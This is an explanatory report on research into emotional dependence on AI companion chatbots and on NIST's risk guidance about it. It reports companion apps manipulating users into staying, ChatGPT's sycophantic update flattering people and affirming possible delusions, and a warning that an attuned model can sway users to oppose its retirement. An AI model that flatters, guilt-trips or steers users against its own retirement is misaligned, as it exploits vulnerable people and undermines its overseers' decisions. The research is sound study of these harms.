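NIST cites only one paper for its warning about emotional entanglement, Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues' *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024). The paper is about Replika, which had more than 10 million users at the time. It uses dialectical inquiry, a method of identifying opposing forces in a situation and examining how they are related.

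The paper describes three tensions. In the "companionship-alienation irony", people turn to a chatbot because they feel alone, but it may isolate them further. The "autonomy-control paradox" is roughly a conflict between users' freedom to have the relationship they want and the company's control of the product. The "utility-ethicality dilemma" arises when features that make the service useful or profitable also raise ethical problems.

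These are reasonable concerns, but an ethical analysis can't establish how often Replika harms its users. This may be why NIST worded its warning so tentatively. A follow-up paper, *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (Ciriello, Chen and colleagues, 2025), drew on 18 interviews, 93 survey responses and 166 social media posts. Half the users saw their chatbot as a friend, 31% as a sexual partner and 19% as a counsellor. They knew it wasn't human, and alternated between feeling connected and alienated.

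NIST could have cited more direct evidence of harm. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. It found harms associated with emotional dependence, in which some users felt that Replika had needs that they had to meet. People who post on such a forum are probably unusually involved with the chatbot, so the posts are good evidence that harm occurs but poor evidence of how common it is.

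### How attachment forms

Many people who become attached to a chatbot weren't looking for a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, found that relationships often grew out of practical use. Someone might ask ChatGPT for help with a job application, mention her recent divorce, and find the reply comforting.

She can then return at any hour, whereas a friend may be asleep or tired of hearing about the divorce. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 frequent users of ChatGPT and Replika, who valued constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance" as well as human-like qualities. The appeal of chatbots therefore comes only partly from the human-like cues that companies build into them, and partly from the ways they differ from people.

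*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how a chatbot's affirming replies, which seem free of judgement, lead users to confide more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it.

Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied whether a chatbot could use a participant's earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with this access and 33 without, but the access had little effect on most other measures. One reason may be that a friendly chatbot seems to know the user even without memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendlier version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation.

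Some companion apps also make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, each time exchanging four messages and then saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. One reply mentioned a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it.

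The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective one increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. People presumably do very little after a goodbye if nothing holds them back, so even this increase may be small in absolute terms. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that relies on them may lose customers.

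De Freitas and colleagues examined two modern companion chatbots and found that users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. If the 37% rate of manipulative replies applied in both cases, users would meet one in about 4% of conversations overall and nearly 20% of the longest. People who already spend the most time with the app would be the most exposed.

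The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed the replies to have this effect. A language model trained on romantic fiction might produce a needy goodbye without anyone intending it. But five of the six apps sold premium extras at the time and three showed advertisements, so their makers had little financial reason to remove such replies. Staying for a few more messages is much less than emotional dependence, and none of these experiments followed people for long enough to detect dependence.

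### What the longer trials found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab together ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

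On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with other people. Neither change is good evidence of the effect of chatbots, because the trial had no comparison group that went without one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The differences between groups were also small. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent with the chatbot, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Because the type of chatbot affected that time, adjusting for it could have distorted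 the randomised comparisons.

In the most quoted result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this part of the study is observational. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI and MIT also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users, and that those who used ChatGPT most again fared worst on average.

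The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for four hours every night.

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They made it more or less "relationship-seeking", in five steps from cold and formal to very warm. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user's life. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about UK politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

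At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to four points after 20 conversations. People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. This sadness grew over time, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

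Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version that produced the most attachment.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting grew while their liking for the chatbot fell. They estimate that about four more people in 100 developed the pattern when they used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When they compared personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version to political conversations with a cold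 one, the difference was about nine in 100.

Wanting a chatbot slightly more and liking it slightly less could be enough to fit the pattern, and the study does not present it as a clinical diagnosis, so the 23% figure does not show how many people became dependent. The comparison between versions is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them.

Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimate was precise enough to make an average benefit or harm larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation unlikely. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) The relationship-seeking versions also had no detectable effect on loneliness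 and social connection.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect this was a missed benefit more than a harm, since people who discussed politics improved compared with those who had a single conversation, while people who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. However, the comparison with people who had a single conversation was not randomised.

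*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The experiment found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against claims that companions are inherently addictive, but with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

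### What happens when people stop

In a November 2026 experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce it (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Only about 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

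Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

Emotional dependence is an unlikely explanation, since few of these people used ChatGPT for company. A simpler explanation is that AI had removed small reasons to talk to other people. If a man can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a leaking tap, he may ring his brother, and they may end up talking about other things. In about 8% of written comments, participants explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

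Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was somewhat larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected, although making the comparison group stop for a day probably reduced this problem.

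The trial may also have excluded the people most dependent on chatbots, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who felt unable to manage without a chatbot would probably have refused.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people choose chatbots?

If lonely people used chatbots twice as much as others, heavy users would be lonelier on average even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A survey would find the same association as if chatbots had caused the loneliness.

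Studies that follow people over time can show which change comes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this in a 2026 paper in *Psychological Science*. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a review by an app company, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which the influence seemed to run both ways. People who used social chatbots more were later lonelier, and lonelier people later used them more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

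This pattern is consistent with loneliness and chatbot use reinforcing each other, but it doesn't prove that they do. Something else, such as a gradual slide into depression, could increase both. The randomised trials suggest that any average effect of light use is small. For heavy use, the decisive experiment would randomly assign people to talk to a companion for either two hours or ten minutes a day. No one seems to have run it, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to it.

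Zhao and colleagues found that participants who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which counts against the idea that harm depends only on hours of use. Participants who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, found that people who actively used AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it than a comparison group, but their self-reported dependence did not rise significantly overall. The heaviest users, however, showed a greater increase in dependence related to withdrawal, meaning discomfort when they were without the AI.

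### How many people are affected?

The largest data set belongs to OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) converted that percentage into a number of people in the same way.

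To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, checked them with mental health experts, and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. The definition of emotional reliance covers signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so someone who simply enjoys talking to ChatGPT should not count.

OpenAI acknowledges that rare conditions are hard to count. If the true share were 0.10%, and the detection system caught 80% of these users but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them wrongly. A system that missed more cases could just as easily underestimate the share. People can also hide their dependence, or never mention the friends they have stopped seeing. The figure covers one week, so the number of people affected at some point in a year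 could be considerably higher.

Surveys give much larger numbers because they measure use rather than dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third of people had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

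Young people may do this more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have a close human friend. The survey can't show whether the companions made anyone lonelier, for the reasons already given.

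### Sycophancy, dependence and delusions

Sycophancy is a plausible cause of emotional dependence, because people enjoy being agreed with and a chatbot can agree for as long as the user likes. It could also make other people seem worse by comparison, because they sometimes disagree.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this had weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check. Its pre-release checks did not include a test specifically for sycophancy.

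The episode illustrates a general problem with training on immediate approval. People may reward a reply that makes them feel good even if it gives them bad advice. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that immediate approval is unreliable, since people liked relationship-seeking versions much more at first than they did a month later.

Sycophancy extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

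Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less inclined to agree. After the sycophantic conversation, people were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title refers to dependence, but willingness to return after one conversation is weak evidence of that, because people also return to services they find useful without being dependent on them.

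*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and more informative experiment. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

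The drop in satisfaction is small, and people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with other people. Their standard of comparison seems to have changed. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, even though it had no memory of previous conversations, and this feeling explained a good part of the difference in satisfaction. The effect could matter a great deal if it kept growing for a year, but three weeks of data aren't enough to determine whether it would grow, level off or fade as the novelty did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

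Removing sycophancy may be unpopular. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These users mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging version tended to praise its objectivity.

The same tendency could be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are sending him signals through their lights. A friend might doubt this, or notice that he hasn't slept. A sycophantic chatbot might agree that the timing is odd and help him look for a pattern. When he returns with more observations, the chatbot treats the earlier ones as established. After several hundred messages, he has a detailed theory, and a chatbot that seems intelligent agrees with it.

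News reports have described cases like this, but it is hard to estimate how often a chatbot causes or worsens a delusion. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, since these conditions occur in every population, including the users of a popular product. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many vulnerable people a sycophantic model could reach, rather than how many it has harmed.

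The experimental evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot can make ordinary people surer of themselves in an everyday quarrel, but a delusion is a very different kind of belief. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving people with psychosis a chatbot that agrees with them. They could compare medical records from before and after a model became more or less sycophantic, if companies shared enough information about who used it.

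Long conversations are a particular concern because a delusion can develop gradually while each reply looks harmless. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long-conversation safeguards among those the company needed to strengthen. OpenAI later reported progress on this, and said clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's reply takes his fear seriously but states plainly that this is impossible.

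### The benefits

People also report benefits, and some evidence supports them. According to Moen, talking to an AI companion in short experiments reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. De Freitas and colleagues attribute such relief to feeling heard. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit a companion with reducing suicidal thoughts. Nobody can verify what those users would otherwise have done, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss their accounts while accepting reports of harm from similar sources.

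The short experiments and the longer trials are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without making her less lonely a month later. Whether the evening's relief is worthwhile depends on what the conversation replaces. A woman caring for a sick parent at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, while a student who stays in his room to talk to a chatbot may be missing dinner with his flatmates.

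Most of the trials also recruited from the general population, and many participants were not especially lonely. A small average effect could result from a substantial benefit for isolated people and a substantial harm for others. The chatbots were general-purpose models, so the results provide little evidence about systems that clinicians designed for therapy.

The benefits and harms of these relationships can be hard to separate. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study treated a chatbot called Alaric as a romantic partner. She told Alaric it had helped keep her alive, and it encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she also felt guilty about not spending enough time with it, and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

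### Where does reliance become over-reliance?

Researchers can identify over-reliance on factual advice fairly clearly, because they can check whether a person accepted a wrong answer. This is harder with emotional support, which has no right answer to compare with. Nguyen and colleagues argue that counting hours or measuring the strength of a person's feelings won't solve this problem, because someone would still have to decide how much comfort is too much.

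They instead define over-reliance by the kind of reliance. **Emotional reliance** means turning to an AI for support and help with one's feelings, which they do not consider a problem in itself. It becomes over-reliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. A widower who tells a chatbot about his day is relying on it, but he is over-relying on it if he can't decide whether to visit his daughter without asking it, or stops answering her calls because the chatbot is enough.

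Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy, published in November 2026, separates 14 behaviours relevant to over-reliance from 35 kinds of harm, such as distress, loss of confidence and damage to other relationships. A person can show the behaviours without suffering harm, and vice versa. NIST's phrase "emotional entanglement" does not distinguish between the two.

The researchers excluded pure role-play and applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

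The 63.2% figure is easy to misread. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, followed by sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is inherently harmful, and both are roughly what a companion chatbot is for. The behaviours closest to their definition of over-reliance were much rarer. Users claimed an exclusive bond in five histories, and in five they said they had no need to talk to others.

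The harm figure also has problems. It includes a man who told Replika that his wife was having an affair and became angry when it asked for his name. He had reason to be upset, but a bad reply is not the same as a damaging relationship. The list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", although emotional dependence is already on the list of behaviours. Some of the reported overlap between over-reliance and harm may therefore come from counting much the same thing twice.

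The taxonomy is still more useful than a single score, because a company can use it to decide what to look for. The company could worry less about affection and more about a user who repeatedly lets the chatbot make her decisions, especially if she also mentions having nobody else. Open models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well in a controlled test, though the examples for several of these came from only a few users. False alarms would be more of a problem in ordinary traffic, where most of the behaviours are rare. A company would also have to monitor very intimate conversations to detect them.

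Transcripts leave out some of the most important evidence. A user who opens the app at four in the morning, for the sixth time that night, may type only "hello." The researchers found only one case of compulsive return to the chatbot, and their systems failed to detect it.

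## What happens when a chatbot people are attached to is changed or withdrawn?

Companies regularly replace, restrict or switch off chatbots. In action GV-1.7-002 of the Profile, NIST lists factors to consider when retiring a generative AI (GAI) system. Most are routine IT concerns, such as data retention, data security and dependencies on other systems, but the last is "Users' emotional entanglement with GAI functions". In MG-2.4-001, NIST says organisations should have a plan for telling people about a shutdown, including the reasons, workarounds, alternatives and a contact.

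People attached to a chatbot may want that particular chatbot, with its tone, jokes and memory of them, so a replacement that scores higher on every test may be no substitute. When a company retires a spreadsheet program, by contrast, its customers can move their files to another one, and a better program makes up for the trouble. People can also lose the chatbot they are attached to without a shutdown, because a new model can change how it talks overnight.

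NIST's wording doesn't cover this second kind of loss well, since GV-1.7-002 is about "decommissioning" systems. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with a chatbot or companion robot. In 11 cases, the company withdrew the companion. In the other 19, it kept the companion available but changed its model, removed a feature or restricted how people could use it. An organisation that read GV-1.7-002 literally would not consider attachment in most of these cases.

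### Replika, February 2023

The company behind Replika disabled the chatbot's erotic role-play in February 2023 over concerns that children might be exposed to it, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). It did not announce the change beforehand. *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a blog post written the following month, reports that features had begun to break in January. On February 12 the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the new filters were "here to stay". By her own account, most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their Replika, so the company had reason to expect a strong reaction.

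Users could still talk to their Replikas, but many felt they had lost someone. One compared the change to being in love with a partner who then "got a damn lobotomy". After the outcry, the company restored some of the erotic features for paying users.

Do and colleagues cite research by Julian De Freitas and others, which found that the change could make a Replika seem like a different individual, and that users mourned and reported worse mental health. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes another case study, in which users treated the change as their companion's death. That case study is probably the paper by Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues that NIST cites, because Lai's summary mentions the same conflicts of values.

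The Replika case came 17 months before the final Profile, so NIST drew on experience as well as foresight in GV-1.7-002. Stanford Law School's May 2024 commentary on the draft already mentioned users' anger at the change to Replika. Its example of a general-purpose assistant that might become a companion was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced only days earlier, and this proved a good prediction.

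### GPT-4o, August 2025 onwards

Fifteen months later, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o as an optional older model.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of them public and most presumably sympathetic to the campaign, so these figures do not measure how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

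Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest, in which users complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief caused by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But Lai's results suggest that grief is only part of the explanation. A person who has spent months learning to work with one model loses something useful when it disappears, even if she never thought of it as a friend. Many users also objected to having no choice. Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights, though the evidence is a correlation between kinds of wording in the posts.

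OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the campaign to save it was still going that October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, but the company was about to withdraw the earliest version there too. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), GPT-4o leaves the API on January 14, 2027.

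Some users mourn newer models too. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called it "painful" and complained that the model's replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some of this may be ordinary annoyance at losing a familiar product.

### Character.AI, October 2025 onwards

Character.AI, which lets users chat with thousands of artificial characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. It was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day. Unlike Replika's users, they had several weeks' warning, but Do and colleagues cite research that found the loss highly distressing for some teenagers.

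A year later, adults faced losing their characters too. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It also reminded them that they could download their data or delete their accounts, and linked to sources of support.

On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its consumer service (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth more than $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Neither sale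 is final. The bankruptcy court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

The new owner intends to keep the service running, and users' accounts, characters and chat histories would move with it. This is probably the best available outcome for someone attached to a character, but it is worrying for privacy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder was incorporated only in November, and that Character.AI tried to conceal who was behind it until the judge required the company to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

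Character.AI says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer, but a teenager who gave a false date of birth could be counted as an adult. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the original $10 million contract relied on a court order to move adults' chats without their further consent, and that its privacy promises ended when the sale closed. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and many of the states had asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

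A user who dislikes these terms can delete her account, but then she loses the character too. The people most attached to the service are therefore the least free to refuse the transfer, and they have probably confided the most. NIST lists data retention and emotional entanglement as separate factors in GV-1.7-002, but here they conflict, because the records that let a relationship continue could also expose the user.

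### Should a company keep a harmful chatbot running?

Do and colleagues studied 30 disruptions, and safety, legal or similar rules were a reason for half of them. In such cases, a company that keeps a harmful chatbot running may make people more dependent on it, but removing it suddenly may distress them and deprive some of their main source of comfort.

Bringing back GPT-4o comforted people who missed it, but it also returned some vulnerable people to a model that OpenAI later said handled difficult mental health conversations worse than an updated GPT-5.

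How strongly users protest is weak evidence of whether a chatbot should be changed or withdrawn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. The most harmful attachments might therefore produce the loudest protests. But treating every protest as a symptom of harmful attachment would be unfair, since people also object to losing something that was good for them.

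Delaying a shutdown usually postpones the distress without preventing it, because few companies will run an old model forever. Suppose a company knows that a companion chatbot makes some isolated users withdraw from their friends. Waiting three months to shut it down is worthwhile only if the delay reduces users' distress by more than the harm the chatbot does in that time. It might if the company uses those months to help people prepare, but if the company simply waits, existing users may become more attached and new ones will join. Closing the chatbot to new users immediately would at least keep the number of affected users from growing.

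### Which ways of ending it hurt least?

The broadest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities related to 19 of the disruptions, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to detect language associated with anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and grief, and compared the trends with those in three unrelated communities. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes, and the language of grief became more intense.

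The responses were worse on several measures when the change removed or restricted something that supported the relationship. They were also worse when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell conversation or mental health resources. In 22 of the 30 cases, companies provided none of these.

This evidence is useful but indirect. Upset people may post more after a change, which would alter the average post even if nobody's health had worsened. The software relies on short sequences of words, so it might misclassify a plea not to "kill" a model. With only 19 events, the effect of practical help is hard to separate from other differences between companies. The study also counts all kinds of help together, so it can't show which works best.

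**Advance notice** has the best direct support. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. But losing a chatbot after one experiment is much less serious than losing a companion of two years. Users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it closed, and many of the 58 in a study by Jaime Banks still described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. With notice, people may also feel some of the grief earlier, as seems to have happened in the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues. I still expect most people would prefer a sad week to an unexplained disappearance, and they can use the time to save conversations or tell a friend.

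**Gradual change** could give people time to develop other habits. Character.AI's two-hour limit partly took this approach, but nobody seems to have compared a gradual reduction with a sudden one. Gradual change probably helps only if the company is open about it. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* examined, about 22% of discussions about models concerned changes in a companion's personality within a supposedly stable version. Users could not tell whether the companion they knew would still be there the next day.

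**Exporting conversations** is comparatively easy to offer. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi do this when the company shifted its focus to business customers. Many Soulmate users tried to recreate their companions on other services, and some ChatGPT users moved theirs to GPT-5, while others thought this was impossible. A transcript doesn't include the model that produced it, so a different model with the same history may sound like an impostor. If the transfer works, any dependence may move to the new service too.

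**Continued access** prevents the loss for as long as the access lasts. It makes most sense when a model is merely old or expensive to run. Releasing the weights would make access permanent, but the company could then no longer withdraw the model, or correct it if it encouraged someone's delusions. When a funding round collapsed, Embodied, which made a robot for young children called Moxie, took the less drastic step of introducing OpenMoxie, a community-run way to preserve the robot's basic functions.

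### What have developers promised?

When Altman restored GPT-4o in August 2025, he promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. OpenAI announced the February 2026 retirement about two weeks in advance. The first removal had come without warning, so this was an improvement, but two weeks was still short notice for someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went further in November 2025 by committing to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that users who value a particular model lose it when it is retired. This is close to NIST's concern, though Anthropic did not mention attachment or dependence. A preserved model can be brought back, but Anthropic did not promise to keep every model available, so users can still lose access on the retirement date.

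Character.AI's promise was narrower. During the bankruptcy, it told subscribers that it intended to warn them before any change that affected paid features, which would not cover someone who talks to a character every night for free.

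## What does the Profile ask organisations to do, and do such measures work?

NIST suggests 212 actions in the Profile and tags 58 of them (27%) with human-AI configuration. Of these, 14 come under Govern, 10 under Map, 23 under Measure and 11 under Manage. That is a lot of advice on a risk NIST explains in three paragraphs, but very little of it deals directly with the five problems in the definition.

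### What the 58 actions cover

The table sorts the actions by subject and puts each one in the group closest to its main purpose.

| Subject | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, monitoring and feedback | 32 | Involve users in tests that include crisis situations (MP-3.4-006) |
| Roles, skills, suppliers and acceptable use | 8 | Decide which queries a chatbot should refuse (GV-3.2-003) |
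| Disclosure and documentation | 8 | Consider telling users that they are dealing with generative AI (MP-5.1-003) |
| Incidents and shutdowns | 7 | Look for the root causes of an incident (MG-4.2-002) |
| Privacy of research participants and others | 3 | Let people revoke consent to the use of their data (MS-2.2-003) |

Someone else might move a few actions between groups, but testing and feedback would remain by far the largest.

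None of the 212 actions mentions automation bias. The word "over-reliance" appears in two, but one is about depending too much on third-party data (GV-6.2-001) and the other about trusting quantitative metrics too much (MP-1.1-003). In the second, NIST also tells organisations to plan for the cognitive biases of people who design and use AI systems, giving confirmation bias, funding bias and groupthink as examples.

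Only three actions in the Profile name anthropomorphism or emotional entanglement. Two of them, GV-1.7-002 on retiring systems and MS-2.5-004 on human-like features of an interface, were mentioned earlier. The third, GV-1.3-001, may be the most important. It covers the risk tiers an organisation uses to decide how much scrutiny each system needs. NIST suggests considering "psychological impacts to humans" when setting these tiers, and gives anthropomorphization, algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement as examples. A company that followed this advice might put a companion chatbot in a higher tier than a tool that drafts invoices, and so test it more thoroughly.

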